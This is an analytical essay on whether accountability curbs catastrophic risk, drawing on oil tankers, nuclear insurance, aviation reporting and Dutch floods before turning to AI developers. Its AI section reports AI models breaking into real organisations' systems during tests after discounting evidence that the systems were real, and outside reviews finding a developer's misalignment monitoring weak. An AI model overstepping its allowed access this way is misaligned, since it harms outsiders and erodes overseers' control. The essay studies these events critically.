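Double hulls came too late to explain the gap. That leaves liability and inspection as possible explanations, and their effects are hard to separate. The US Coast Guard began identifying high-risk ships and boarding some of them at sea before letting them into port. Oil companies began sharing their inspection reports on the tankers they hired. The National Research Council found only anecdotal evidence that fear of liability had improved the ships. But an oil company that had seen what the Exxon Valdez spill cost Exxon had a good reason to inspect tankers more carefully, so liability may have prompted some of the inspections.

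Soon after the Act passed, the Oil & Gas Journal's *U.S. Oil Spill Law to Cause Growing Tanker Problem* reported that tanker owners around the world were looking for ways to shield themselves, some of which could make spills more likely. According to *Liability and organizational choice* (2002), oil companies contracted out less of their shipping, rather than hiring small firms with too few assets to pay damages and leaving them to face the lawsuits. The paper's explanation is that a firm with little to lose takes less care, and its spills can cost the oil company more than the company saves by passing on the liability.

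The Act was less strict on offshore drilling. According to the Congressional Research Service, an operator had to pay for the whole cleanup but no more than $75 million for other damage, unless it had been grossly negligent. In 2010, an explosion on the Deepwater Horizon drilling platform killed 11 people, and the well released about 15 times as much oil as the Exxon Valdez had. One blowout is not enough evidence that the cap made anyone careless. According to Insurance Journal's *Oil Spills Dropped Dramatically Last Decade* (2022), spills from tankers and pipelines fell sharply between the 1990s and the 2010s, while the amount of oil spilled from rigs and platforms rose. Apart from the Deepwater Horizon spill, the rise was mainly due to more offshore work.

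### Bankers who answer for their departments

American states once used double liability to make bank shareholders more careful. Britain has tried to make senior managers more careful since the 2008 financial crisis and the discovery that bankers had manipulated LIBOR, a benchmark interest rate. In 2013, a parliamentary commission proposed holding executives liable for wrongdoing in their area even if they did not know about it. The government accepted the idea and then retreated, according to *UK invites more bank failures by backtracking on executive liability* (Kay, 2015).

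Under the milder rule that took effect in 2016, each senior manager has a defined area of responsibility. A regulator can punish the manager for the bank's breach of its rules in that area only if it can show that the manager failed to take reasonable steps to prevent the breach. In 2018, for example, a botched computer upgrade locked many TSB customers out of their accounts. Regulators fined the bank £48.65 million and later fined its former chief information officer £81,620.

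According to Mondaq's *Banks are now less likely to take risks*, the trade association UK Finance surveyed 60 senior managers at 25 institutions and concluded that banks had become more cautious. But few managers would tell their own trade association that they were still taking reckless risks. Hickman (2023), in *Reforming Bank Culture*, judged that the rule was sound in principle but fell short in practice. Some people in the industry also complain that it makes managers call their lawyers and protect themselves rather than the bank's customers.

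The rule's effect would be hard to find in banks' losses, because regulators also made banks hold more capital after the crisis. Comparing banks with investment firms might help. The rule covered banks before it covered most investment firms, so researchers could check whether risk-taking changed at the banks first. Banks and investment firms differ in many other ways, but this comparison would be better evidence than a survey of managers.

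### Nuclear plants that insure one another

In 1957, the US Congress passed the Price-Anderson Act, which shields the owners of nuclear plants from part of the loss after an accident by limiting what they can owe the public. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Nuclear Insurance and Disaster Relief* explains that the limit was meant to encourage private investment.

The money comes in two layers. Each plant site has $500 million of private insurance. If the damage is greater, the owners of every covered reactor in the country pay a share, up to $165.9 million per reactor. With 95 reactors, the two layers totaled about $16.3 billion, according to the Congressional Research Service (2025). Owners can spread their payments over several years, up to $24.7 million a year per reactor. If the money runs out, Congress decides whether to provide more.

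If an American reactor accident did $92 billion of damage, the amount at stake in the lawsuit by TEPCO's shareholders, the whole industry would cover about 18 per cent of it. The reactor's owner would pay less than 0.2 per cent through the shared layer. The owner would also lose the reactor, which could be worth billions of dollars, and this gives it a strong reason to prevent a meltdown. But that loss is the same whether the wind carries the radioactive material out to sea or over a city, so it gives the owner no extra reason to pay for measures that would protect the public once a meltdown had begun.

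Nobody knows whether the Price-Anderson Act's cap on liability has made American nuclear plants less safe. The Congressional Research Service notes that no accident has done more damage to the public than the first layer of insurance could cover, so owners have never had to make the shared payments. The Act also covers all American commercial reactors, so there is no similar group without a cap to compare them with.

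The shared layer also makes an accident at one plant expensive for the owners of all the others. This may be more useful, because it gives them a financial reason to care whether their competitors are careful.

### Inspectors from other nuclear plants

In March 1979, a reactor at the Three Mile Island plant in Pennsylvania partly melted down. The owners of American nuclear plants responded by setting up the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) to inspect one another's plants. They also agreed on mutual insurance, according to *Industry response to Three Mile Island*, a 1979 article.

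INPO sent teams of experienced operators to every plant. Membership was voluntary in theory, but Devanney, a commentator on nuclear power, writes that a plant outside INPO would find it almost impossible to get insured. In Devanney's view, the owners had belatedly realised that the Price-Anderson Act made them each other's insurers. That may partly explain their support for INPO, but the shared payments were far smaller in 1979 than they are now. Owners probably had more to fear from the public and Congress, since another meltdown anywhere could have closed every plant.

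In *Hostages of Each Other*, which draws on well over 100 interviews, Rees found that safety practices had been appalling before the Three Mile Island accident and that the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) then did much to change them. Emergency shutdowns, a common sign of trouble, became much rarer at American reactors over the two decades after the accident.

INPO was not the only cause of this improvement. *Three Mile Island and the Federal Reform of the Nuclear Power Industry* describes how the federal government also adopted much stricter inspections after the accident. Owners had a commercial motive too, because a reactor earns nothing while shut down. INPO inspected every plant, so nobody can compare its members with similar plants that did not join.

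The case of the Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania suggests that mutual inspection worked partly because the federal regulator, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), could close a plant, while other owners could only embarrass a bad operator. INPO had criticised Peach Bottom for years without much result. In 1987, the NRC found that operators had been sleeping on duty and ordered the plant to shut down. INPO then told the owner's board that the company's management had failed, and its top executives soon left.

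### What a licence can and cannot prevent

Nuclear licensing lets an outside regulator refuse a risk before anyone gets hurt, because an owner who cannot satisfy the regulator cannot run the plant. Unlike liability, this power does not depend on whether the company could pay for a disaster.

But the regulator has to find the problem and be willing to act on it. The Project on Government Oversight's *Who the Hell is Regulating Who?* (1996) argued that the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) favoured the industry and had left some high-priority safety issues open for nearly 20 years. The NRC had licensed Three Mile Island, and Japan's regulator had licensed Fukushima, before the accidents there. A regulator's staff can also be shielded from consequences if they are far from the plant or leave their jobs before an accident happens.

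The Union of Concerned Scientists, an advocacy group that has often criticised the nuclear industry, followed a group of American nuclear plants for a year to see who found their safety problems. Workers found some, Nuclear Regulatory Commission inspectors found others, and some came to light only when equipment broke. The plants' internal auditors found none. This is good evidence that a company should not rely only on its own auditors, although the sample is too small to show how well auditors do in general.

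The effect of licensing on accidents is very hard to measure, because governments require all power reactors to be licensed, which leaves no unlicensed ones for comparison. A weaker test may become possible in the United States. The NRC approved a new licensing framework in March 2026, and the Trump administration wants to quadruple the country's nuclear capacity by 2050, according to Legis1. Researchers could compare the faults that inspectors find at plants licensed under the old and new rules, but the new plants would also have newer designs, which could explain any difference.

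### Pilots who report their own mistakes

In December 1974, an airliner approaching Washington crashed into a mountain, killing all 92 people aboard. The crew had misunderstood an instruction from air traffic control and descended too early. Investigators learned that six weeks earlier, a crew from another airline had made the same mistake and barely missed the mountain. *Cross-Industry Applications of a Confidential Reporting Model* explains that this second airline had warned its own pilots, but nobody had told the other airlines.

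The pilots, who died in the crash with their passengers, already had their own lives at stake, so a larger penalty would not have made them more careful. They needed to know what had happened to the other crew.

The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which regulates American aviation, set up a reporting programme in 1975. After six months it had received no reports, according to AOPA, an association of aircraft owners and pilots. Pilots did not want to report their mistakes to the agency that could suspend their licences. Their union argued that someone else should receive the reports, and the FAA brought in the space agency NASA, which could not punish pilots.

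NASA has run the Aviation Safety Reporting System since 1976. It removes names before sharing what it learns, and the FAA generally does not penalise a pilot for an unintentional violation reported within ten days, unless it involves a crime or an accident. By September 2017, NASA had received more than 1,485,000 reports and sent out more than 6,350 safety alerts, about one for every 230 reports (NASA, 2017).

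These figures show that pilots used the system, and some of the alerts must have removed real hazards, but they don't show how many crashes it prevented. Flying became much safer over the same decades for many reasons, including more reliable engines and better training. Around the time of the 1974 crash, the FAA also ordered airlines to install alarms for this kind of accident, which warn pilots when they are too close to the ground.

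Near misses are useful partly because they are so common. NASA's *Acquisition and Use of Incident Data* points out that the crew usually survive and will often talk about what happened if they have some protection, and that there is rarely a lawsuit to discourage them. After a fatal crash, the people who know the most may be dead, and others may be consulting lawyers before they talk.

The system does not punish mistakes, which seems to go against Diamond's advice to expose decision-makers to the consequences of their decisions. But it addresses ignorance, and would do little to sway an airline executive who knew about a fault and did not want to pay for the repair.

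### Did sharing the danger protect the Dutch?

Dutch landowners began forming water boards in the Middle Ages to look after dikes and drains. A board could tax the land it protected and punish people who neglected their stretch of dike. Its members generally farmed behind the same dikes as everyone else. If Diamond is right about polders, water boards should have been unusually good at preparing for floods.

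The boards kept much low land habitable for centuries. But by the middle of the twentieth century, there were more than 2,500 of them, and many were too small and poor to pay for major works. Builders had made the dikes half a metre higher than the highest known water level, according to EBSCO. This protected people from a repeat of the worst flood on record but not from a much worse one. In 1939, the engineer P. J. Wemelsfelder used tide records to show that higher floods were bound to come.

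Johan van Veen, an engineer at the national public works ministry, had warned of a disastrous flood since the 1930s, but almost no one listened, according to Canon van Nederland's *The great flood*. His superiors considered him a difficult man, according to Design Museum Den Bosch's *Ominous advice regarding closing off Zeeland*. In 1943, officials at the ministry said that most dikes would not withstand very high tides, but the war and then the rebuilding of the country took priority. On 29 January 1953, van Veen submitted a plan to dam several of the sea inlets in the south-west.

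The storm broke through the dikes two days later. The sea made 96 large breaches and nearly 400 small ones, and 1,836 people drowned, according to the Watersnoodmuseum's *The history of the Delta Works*. Many residents had not been worried that evening, although the water was already dangerously high. Armies had deliberately flooded parts of the province of Zeeland during the war, and people expected something similar. The authorities also said there was no reason to panic, the Watersnoodmuseum recounts.

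Diamond could reply that those in charge of the national budget were partly shielded. The flood did most of its damage in Zeeland and on the islands of South Holland, while ministers worked in The Hague, behind other dikes. That may help explain why the government put other things first, but not why people who slept below sea level in Zeeland were so calm, or why local boards had not demanded more.

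After the flood, the government quickly appointed a committee, which studied a century of storm records and recommended much stronger defences. Dikes in the most heavily populated part of the country were to withstand a water level expected only once in 10,000 years. Engineers closed off most of the inlets in the south-west, using many of van Veen's ideas, and the sea has not broken through since.

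Similarly, a flood in 1916 drowned people around the Zuiderzee, a large inlet in the north, and two years later parliament approved a dam to close the inlet off from the sea. Sharing the danger seems to have made the Dutch willing to pay for protection once they had seen what a flood could do, but it did not make them anticipate a flood larger than any they remembered. They needed van Veen's warnings, Wemelsfelder's calculations, and someone with enough power to act on them.

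The polder is therefore much weaker evidence for Diamond's claim than he suggests in his lecture. It is least reassuring about a catastrophe that a society could not survive, because nobody would be left to improve its defences afterwards.

### What voters reward

Elections let the people at risk remove leaders who neglect them. This can reduce risk only if voters notice when a leader has prepared well. Healy and Malhotra (2009), in *Myopic Voters and Natural Disaster Policy*, tested whether they do by comparing natural disasters, government spending and election results in the United States.

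Voters rewarded the president's party for spending on disaster relief but not for spending on preparation. Between 1988 and 2004, doubling relief before an election raised the party's share of the vote by about half a percentage point on average, which might help to win a close election. Yet Healy and Malhotra estimated that each dollar spent on preparation prevented about $15 of future damage.

This can happen even if voters care a great deal about floods, because they can see a relief cheque but not the damage that a stronger levee prevented. Much of the benefit comes after the president has left office, when someone else may get the credit. Between 1985 and 2010, only 3 per cent of federal disaster spending went to preparation, according to Route Fifty's *Why People Resist Disaster Preparedness Spending* (2021).

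The $15 figure is an average, and the return would probably fall once the government had paid for the cheapest and most useful measures. Healy and Malhotra's explanation, that voters are short-sighted, may be wrong. In a later study described by Route Fifty, personal experience of disasters made little difference to whether people supported spending on preparation. People opposed the spending mainly because they did not know, or misunderstood, how much better preparation works than relief.

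If so, many voters are badly informed, which is easier to fix than short-sightedness. The result is also further evidence against the idea that exposure alone makes people careful, because Americans who had lived through disasters were still unlikely to support preparation if they did not know that it worked. The Dutch after 1953 had both a recent disaster and a detailed plan, which may be why they supported such expensive defences.

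### Judging the decision or the result

Outcome accountability means judging people by how things turned out, as voters do when they punish a president after a flood. The alternative is process accountability, which means judging how well they made the decision. Reviewers using it to assess a dike would check whether officials had studied the tide records and answered van Veen's objections, even if no flood had happened yet.

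Psychologists have generally found that holding people to account for how they decide, known as process accountability, improves judgement more reliably than holding them to account for the result. One reason is that people who expect to be judged on the result may refuse to give up on a failing plan, which psychologists call escalation of commitment. *Process Accountability as a De-Escalation Technique* gives the examples of construction projects whose costs keep rising and investors who hold on to losing shares.

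In a 1992 experiment, Itamar Simonson and Barry Staw asked volunteers to invest a company's money in a product, told them the product was doing badly, and let them decide how much more to spend on it. Volunteers who expected to justify how they made the decision were less inclined to keep funding the product, while those held responsible for the result were more inclined to.

Volunteers judged on results have a mild version of the motive behind gambling for resurrection, because giving up a bad investment means admitting failure. Volunteers judged on how they made the decision can give it up and still look competent, since doing so shows good judgement. Having to explain a decision also encourages people to look for its weaknesses before someone else does, whereas the threat of punishment for a bad result can make them too anxious to think clearly.

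Outcome accountability also works poorly for rare disasters because careless and careful people nearly always get the same result. Suppose a careless manager runs a plant with a 1 in 1,000 chance of disaster each year, and a careful one runs a plant with a 1 in 10,000 chance. Over ten years, the careless manager has a 99 per cent chance of avoiding disaster, and the careful one has a 99.9 per cent chance. Anyone who judged them by results would probably promote both, whereas an inspector who looked at their maintenance could tell them apart in a week.

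Process accountability does not always help, however. *The Effects of Process and Outcome Accountability on Judgment Process and Performance* (De Langhe, van Osselaer and Wierenga, 2011) reports three experiments in which people made predictions from several clues. People who had to justify their method did better than people who answered for their results when each clue had its own separate effect, but the advantage disappeared when the meaning of one clue depended on the others. For example, a warm tank might be harmless unless a particular valve is also closed. Many industrial accidents involve such combinations of faults. Having to explain a judgement encourages step-by-step analysis, which is less useful for recognising them.

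Laboratory experiments also leave out much of what happens at work. Patil, Vieider and Tetlock point out in *Process Versus Outcome Accountability* that researchers have paid too little attention to the relationships between people and those they answer to. An employee who has worked for the same manager for years may learn which paperwork keeps the manager happy. Procedures can also go wrong, as NASA's did with the O-rings, so a process review is useful only if reviewers can question the process itself.

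### When accountability works, and when it runs out

The stronger cases had several things in common. Tanker owners and pilots had frequent small accidents or near misses, which people could learn from before a much larger disaster. Someone outside the organisation could also see the problem, whether a Coast Guard inspector, NASA or an operator from another nuclear plant. In shipping and nuclear power, that outsider had the support of an authority that could stop the ship or close the plant.

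The rules also applied to every competitor. The Oil Pollution Act covered foreign tankers as well as American ones, so careful shipowners did not lose business in American ports to exempt rivals. INPO inspected every American nuclear plant. Competitors had a reason to support strict standards where one company's accident could hurt all the others.

Making companies pay for harm afterwards is a weaker check on larger disasters, because legal caps and companies' assets limit how much they pay. Under the $16.3 billion cap, American nuclear plant owners and their insurers would pay for all of a $10 billion accident but only 1% of a $1.63 trillion one. Governments are also more likely to step in when a company can't pay for a disaster, as Japan's did with TEPCO. Executives may count on this help in advance.

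Large claims also take a long time to settle. In 1994, a jury awarded $5 billion in punitive damages for the 1989 Exxon Valdez spill. Exxon appealed, and in 2008 the US Supreme Court cut the award to about $500 million. By then, many of the executives who had made decisions about tanker safety in the 1980s would have retired. Insurers can bring some of the cost forward by charging careless companies more each year, but they need data on past accidents to set the price, and there have been very few nuclear meltdowns compared with thousands of tanker spills.

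Making companies pay for harm afterwards cannot work for a catastrophe that destroys a society, because the society would lose its courts and insurers too. Inspections and licences can still reduce such a risk, since they happen before the harm and do not depend on the company's assets. But they require inspectors who understand the danger and authorities who act on their warnings. Before the 1953 flood, the Dutch authorities ignored an expert who had understood the danger.

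## Are the people who lead AI development shielded from its risks?

The people who lead AI development are shielded from much of the harm their companies could do to outsiders, although human extinction would kill them too. They don't deny the danger in the way Diamond's insulated elites might. Some have publicly given a higher chance of catastrophe than the typical AI researcher does. Their companies have loosened safety promises and resisted some rules, while several chief executives have asked for a slowdown that would bind everyone. Competition explains this combination at least as well as shielding does.

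### Who controls the companies

In late 2026, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google were ahead of other frontier AI developers. Meta and SpaceX also built very large models, and the best Chinese companies were some months behind. SpaceX, Elon Musk's rocket company, had recently merged with his AI company, xAI, when it raised $75 billion in its first public share sale (Ruwitch, 2026, *SpaceX blasts off with a record-breaking $75 billion IPO*).

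Founders have the final say in most of these companies. Musk owns SpaceX shares with ten votes each, and the holders of those shares elect most of the board. SpaceX's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) warns buyers of its shares that he will be able to decide any matter that needs shareholders' approval. Mark Zuckerberg has more than half the votes at Meta with less than 15 per cent of the shares. Google's founders, Larry Page and Sergey Brin, hold a majority of the votes in its parent company, Alphabet. At OpenAI, by contrast, a nonprofit foundation has appointed the board since a restructuring in October 2025.

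Anthropic's seven co-founders will jointly hold a single share that carries 50.1 per cent of the votes on most matters, according to the company's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026). A separate body, the Long-Term Benefit Trust, elects most of the board. Its trustees, who include the former US Federal Reserve chairman Ben Bernanke, have no financial stake in the company. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (2026), the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz points out that the founders and employees together can overrule the trust.

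Anthropic's founders will keep their control of the company even after they give away most of their shares. Lichtenberg (2026), in *Anthropic's dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk*, reports that each founder owns about 240 million shares and has pledged to give away 80 per cent of their stake. On his figures, the seven founders together own roughly a tenth of the company. If Anthropic were worth $1 trillion, the gift would reduce each founder's stake from about $14 billion to $3 billion, but the special share would still carry 50.1 per cent of the votes.

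Giving away shares doesn't necessarily make AI leaders more reckless, because it reduces their part of the profit from a risky product as much as their part of the loss.

Founders who can't be fired are insulated from their shareholders, but they are also freer to give up profit for safety. They have less reason to take a big risk to recover from poor results than a chief executive who might lose the job after two bad quarters. Anthropic is a public benefit corporation, so it must balance shareholders' interests against a public purpose. Axios' *Anthropic IPO storylines to watch* (2026) suggests that some investors may value its shares less for that reason.

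### Who would bear each kind of harm

| Harm | Who would bear most of it | What the developer's leaders could lose |
|---|---|---|
| A model breaks into an outsider's computer systems | The owner of the systems and its customers | Reputation, and the cost of any lawsuit |
| AI investments fail | Shareholders, lenders and suppliers | Much of their wealth, except what they have already taken out |
| AI replaces workers | People who lose jobs or wages | Very little |
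| Someone uses a model to build a weapon | The victims | Reputation, and at most the company's assets |
| People lose control of an AI system | Outsiders, or everyone in the worst case | Anything from reputation to their lives |

The first kind of harm has already happened. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four tests in which its Claude models broke into real organisations' systems. The company running the tests had told the models they were in a simulation with no internet access, but a configuration mistake had connected them to the internet. Anthropic's first search, through about 141,000 test records, missed one of the four incidents. A later search of 481 million records found no others as serious, and Anthropic notified everyone affected. Meta and Google have also confirmed that their models entered real companies' systems during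 tests (CNN, *An AI model from Meta also hacked another company during testing*, 2026; The Indian Express, *Gemini hacked three companies in first known breakout by Google's AI*, 2026).

Outsiders bore the risk of these tests without agreeing to it, so the incidents are a clear externality. They are weaker evidence that anyone underweighted the risk, because the testers thought the models were offline. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body with no product to sell, had a similar incident while testing a Claude model. That suggests this kind of mistake can happen without a profit motive, although the institute would not have borne most of the damage either.

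Financial losses would spread much further. In November 2026, the Bank of England warned that borrowing for AI was adding to risks in the global financial system. According to Reuters' *Bank of England sees growing financial risks as AI borrowing surges* (2026), the largest cloud companies were on course to issue more than $300 billion of bonds that year, and the Bank called AI financing "increasingly complex, circular and opaque". In circular financing, for example, a chipmaker invests in an AI developer, which spends the money on the chipmaker's chips. If the developer fails, the chipmaker loses both its investment and a customer.

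Anthropic has committed to spend roughly $800 billion on computing power and has $131 billion in hand, according to Mowshowitz. The commitments equal about 12 years of revenue at the rate of the third quarter of 2026. That revenue had grown by 45 per cent in three months, so Anthropic may well be able to pay. If it could not, limited liability would protect its shareholders from the unpaid balance, and its suppliers and their lenders would bear the loss. The founders would still lose most of their wealth, as many heads of banks did in 2008.

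People who lose their jobs to AI generally have no legal claim against the company that built the model, so even strict liability would not make developers take this loss into account. Society as a whole may still benefit if customers gain more than the workers lose. Job losses are a catastrophic technology risk only if there are enough of them to ruin a society.

Misuse of an AI model could kill many people who had no part in decisions about its safeguards. Anthropic uses automatic filters to stop its models from helping anyone build a biological weapon. For eleven months, these filters did not run on the platforms where contractors rate the models' answers, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*. About 50,000 people had access. Outside firms had vetted them, and their access doesn't show that anyone misused the models. Anthropic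 disclosed the lapse in its August 2026 risk report.

### Do leaders play down the danger?

AI leaders' public estimates of risk don't fit the idea that being shielded makes them complacent. If it did, we would expect them to state lower risks than outside experts do. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, said in 2025 that there was a 25 per cent chance of things going "really, really badly". Elon Musk has given figures of between 10 and 20 per cent. Grace, Stewart and colleagues surveyed 2,778 AI researchers for *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024). The median estimate of the chance of human extinction or a similarly permanent loss of control was between 5 and 10 per cent, depending on the wording of the question. These figures are not strictly comparable, because things could go very badly without anything close to extinction.

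Some employees are just as worried. In September 2026, the researcher Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic and accused both it and OpenAI of "gambling with our lives" (Stoller, 2026, *Under Cover Of AI Doomsday, Big Tech Is Writing Its Own Rules*). Evan Hubinger, a researcher still at Anthropic, replied that most of his colleagues agreed about the danger. He put the chance that AI "could kill all humans" at more than 10 per cent, according to CBS News' *Anthropic researcher says more than 10% chance AI "could kill all humans"*. Anthropic was then about to sell shares to the public.

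The outside experts who spoke up that week expressed similar views. Chivers (2026) reports in *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher's human extinction warning* that Paul Christiano, a safety researcher who used to work at OpenAI, saw a "meaningful risk" that people would irreversibly lose control of AI in the very near term.

The public is more pessimistic than experts about AI in general. In the Pew Research Center's *How the U.S. Public and AI Experts View Artificial Intelligence* (2025), 17 per cent of American adults expected AI to have a positive effect on the country over the next 20 years, compared with 56 per cent of AI experts. The question was not about catastrophe, though, and most of the experts were not company leaders.

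These leaders give high estimates of the risk, so ignorance is an unlikely explanation for what they do. But they may still give the danger too little weight. Amodei could believe in a one-in-four chance of disaster and still act differently from someone who counted everyone's losses equally.

Companies have been more reassuring when they address investors and politicians. Mowshowitz found that Anthropic mentions existential risk only briefly in its S-1 and plays down the danger "quite a lot", though Lichtenberg notes that it does warn of "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity". In a letter to Congress, Anthropic blamed the break-ins on the configuration mistake rather than on misaligned goals, but later backed away from that explanation. In its September assessment, the company concluded that the models had behaved badly by discounting evidence that the systems were real.

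### An outside opinion on Anthropic's risk report

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, has checked whether Anthropic's own account of its risks is too optimistic. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) rated the risk of catastrophic harm from misaligned models, which pursue goals their developers did not intend, as low. The company's February report had rated the same risk as very low.

Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) wrote METR's October response, *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. Their best guess was that the risk was indeed low, but mainly because the models were not capable enough to cause a catastrophe. They gave much less credit to Anthropic's safeguards and training, and called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment". They were not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk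 if there were one. Examples withheld from the public version also led them to think Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the published evidence suggested.

If METR is right, the rating is low because Anthropic's models have had limited capabilities, not because its safeguards are strong, and each more capable model reduces that safety. According to Mowshowitz, Anthropic's core business plan is to have its models improve their successors.

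METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (November 2026) reached a similar verdict on AI that speeds up AI research. METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's models in mid-July was low, but thought the models might already have crossed the company's early-warning threshold.

In both reviews, METR saw more cause for concern than Anthropic had. We would expect this of a shielded company, but also of any organisation that assesses its own work. We cannot tell from two reviews of one company by one evaluator whether other developers are better or worse. Anthropic also gave METR unusual access to its private data.

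There are also reasons to doubt that METR is independent enough. Its October review was fairly brief and relied only on Anthropic's internal report, and METR needed the company's permission to publish it. Anthropic removed nothing from that review, but in November it removed most of the evidence the evaluators had found most informative from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), saying the details might help rival developers. Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, argues that METR has too few staff, that some of them have close friends at AI companies, and that Anthropic can withdraw its access at any time. These ties would make METR more likely to be too lenient, so its criticisms deserve more weight than its reassurance.

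### Broken promises and costly ones

Anthropic once promised to slow down or stop if it could not show that its models were safe enough, whatever its rivals did. The latest version of its safety policy drops that commitment, according to a list of complaints by the AI policy advocate Nathan Calvin, reproduced in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (Mowshowitz, 2026). Calvin also criticises a separate compliance document for placing no binding limits on how Anthropic uses models internally. Amodei replied that the company needed flexibility.

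OpenAI had already taken a similar step in April 2025, when it said it might relax its own safety requirements if another developer released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards.

Companies have also tried to shape the rules. Anthropic shared a draft bill with Congress that, on Calvin's reading, would have overridden much of state law and made it very hard for the federal government to block a new model. Amodei conceded that the company could have handled this better. In August 2025, OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, helped launch Leading the Future, a political fund with more than $100 million that supports candidates who favour light regulation.

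Amodei answered Calvin with a list of his own. He said that Anthropic had supported a California safety law when regulation was unpopular, built strict filters against biological weapons, and delayed the release of a powerful model called Mythos. He added that it had refused to sell to companies based in China and had given about 5 per cent of its stock to a public benefit fund. Mowshowitz agrees that these decisions were expensive, but thinks other considerations compelled Anthropic to make several of them.

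Both lists can be accurate. A company that did not care about harm to outsiders would probably not have turned away Chinese customers or delayed its best model. But a company that gave that harm full weight would have had a strong reason to keep its promise to stop, unless it expected a less careful rival to take its place.

### Are the calls to slow down sincere?

In July 2026, more than 1,100 employees of AI companies signed an open letter, *Pacing the Frontier*, asking the US government to support an international effort to develop tools that could "deliberately pace" automated AI research. Amodei called for a slowdown in September. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, agreed on the "need to pace the frontier", according to Hindustan Times' *AI 'doomsday' debate* (2026). Musk and Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, also backed the call.

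AI leaders' calls to slow development are the strongest evidence against the idea that they ignore the danger because they are safe from it. Mine owners in Montana, by contrast, did not ask the state to slow down mining. Many AI researchers hold a position close to the leaders', and more than half of those in a recent survey wanted to slow or stop frontier development (Sandle, 2026, *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk*).

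Critics see self-interest instead. Stoller argues that the companies are using talk of doomsday to write their own rules. David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, called a more detailed plan that Amodei published in November "regulatory capture", according to Axios' *AI leaders beg* (2026). Lennard (2026) argues in *Tech CEOs' Doomsaying Is a Distraction from Real, Existing Harms of AI* that, whatever the executives believe, talk of extinction lets them avoid dealing with harms that AI is already doing, at a time when opposition to data centres is growing.

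Whether a rule favours established companies depends on its design. If every developer had to spend $50 million a year on safety tests, Anthropic would spend less than a thousandth of its revenue on them, but a start-up might have to close. A limit on how fast the most capable models can improve would instead hold back the leaders while smaller and foreign rivals caught up, so a leading company would be unlikely to support one purely for profit.

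The timing is also hard to reconcile with a plan to attract investors. AI shares fell during the September warnings, as Lennard acknowledges, and Anthropic was then preparing to sell its own shares. Altman said that a share sale by OpenAI would be "ill-advised" for now.

Still, leaders risk little by calling for a slowdown that may never happen. Amodei made one promise that doesn't depend on other companies, to let outside evaluators work inside Anthropic with access like an employee's. On Mowshowitz's reading of the S-1, Anthropic will do the rest only if the whole industry does. That condition could be an excuse or what a worried company in a race would do.

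### A race without shielding

In *Racing to the Precipice* (2016), Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman showed that competition can produce extreme risk even if disaster would ruin every competitor. In their model, several teams race to build a very powerful AI. Each team's skill is drawn at random between 0 and μ, and each team chooses a safety level s between 0 and 1. Safety slows a team down, so its score is its skill minus its safety level. The team with the highest score wins, and its AI is safe with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster.

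A team that wins safely gets 1, and a disaster gives everybody 0. If another team wins safely, the losers get 1 − e, where e stands for enmity. The teams don't mind who wins when e is 0, but think losing is as bad as a disaster when e is 1.

Suppose there are n teams and none knows how skilled anyone is, including itself. A team that gives up a small amount of safety, d, raises its chance of winning by d/μ. Winning rather than losing is worth e × s to it, so it gains e × s × d/μ. But it already had a 1 in n chance of winning, and its victory would now be less safe, which costs it d/n. The teams stop cutting safety when the gain and the cost are equal, which happens when

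s = μ ÷ (n × e)

If the calculated safety level, s, is more than 1, the teams choose complete safety. With two teams, full enmity (how much each team cares about losing) and μ (how much skill matters) equal to 1, s is 0.5, so there is a 50 per cent chance of disaster. With four teams, the chance rises to 75 per cent. With two teams, the risk falls to zero if they care only half as much about losing, or if skill matters twice as much.

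Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman also found that more information makes the race more dangerous. If everyone's skill is public, the leading team chooses only as much safety as its lead allows. With full enmity, a team that is 0.1 ahead chooses a safety level of 0.1, whereas a team that is 1 ahead can be completely safe. This gives some support to Amodei's view that a careful company does more good at the front of the race, but only if it gets far enough ahead to slow down.

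It is easy to add shielding to the model. Suppose that every team would keep something worth k even after a disaster. The same reasoning then gives

s = μ × (1 − k) ÷ (n × e)

In the two-team race, a k of 0.2 raises the chance of disaster from 50 to 60 per cent. So shielding and competition each make the other more harmful. With only one team, shielding would do no harm in this model, because safety only slows a team down and a lone team has no rival to beat. Real safety measures also cost money, so a shielded monopolist could still neglect them.

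The model leaves out a lot, including that real developers can share the market, learn from accidents and change course, and that nobody knows the true odds. It also takes enmity as given, although leaders can talk themselves into believing that a rival's victory would be a disaster. Still, the model shows that reckless behaviour alone cannot prove that leaders are shielded.

### Telling shielding from competition

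Competition gives a company little reason to skip precautions that barely slow it down, but a company shielded from the consequences might still neglect them. Checking that a test is really offline and running an existing filter on contractors' conversations both seem to be such precautions. Anthropic's lapses in both are therefore slight evidence that competition isn't the whole explanation. They could also be honest oversights, or the result of staff hurrying because of the race.

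Leaders' reactions to rules that bind every developer equally are another way to test whether competition or shielding is the main problem. If it is competition, leaders should welcome such rules, because they could be careful without falling behind. They should resist any rule that makes them pay for harm to outsiders if the main problem is shielding, even when their rivals must pay too. The evidence so far is mixed, since the same industry has produced both the September calls and Leading the Future. Knowing which provisions the companies' lobbyists try to remove in private would help.

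Researchers could also test whether competition drives the risk by studying companies that gain a comfortable lead. If it does, those companies should test their models for longer and release them later, even though their leaders have no more to lose than before. Anthropic's delay of Mythos could be an example, but one delay is not enough to establish a pattern.

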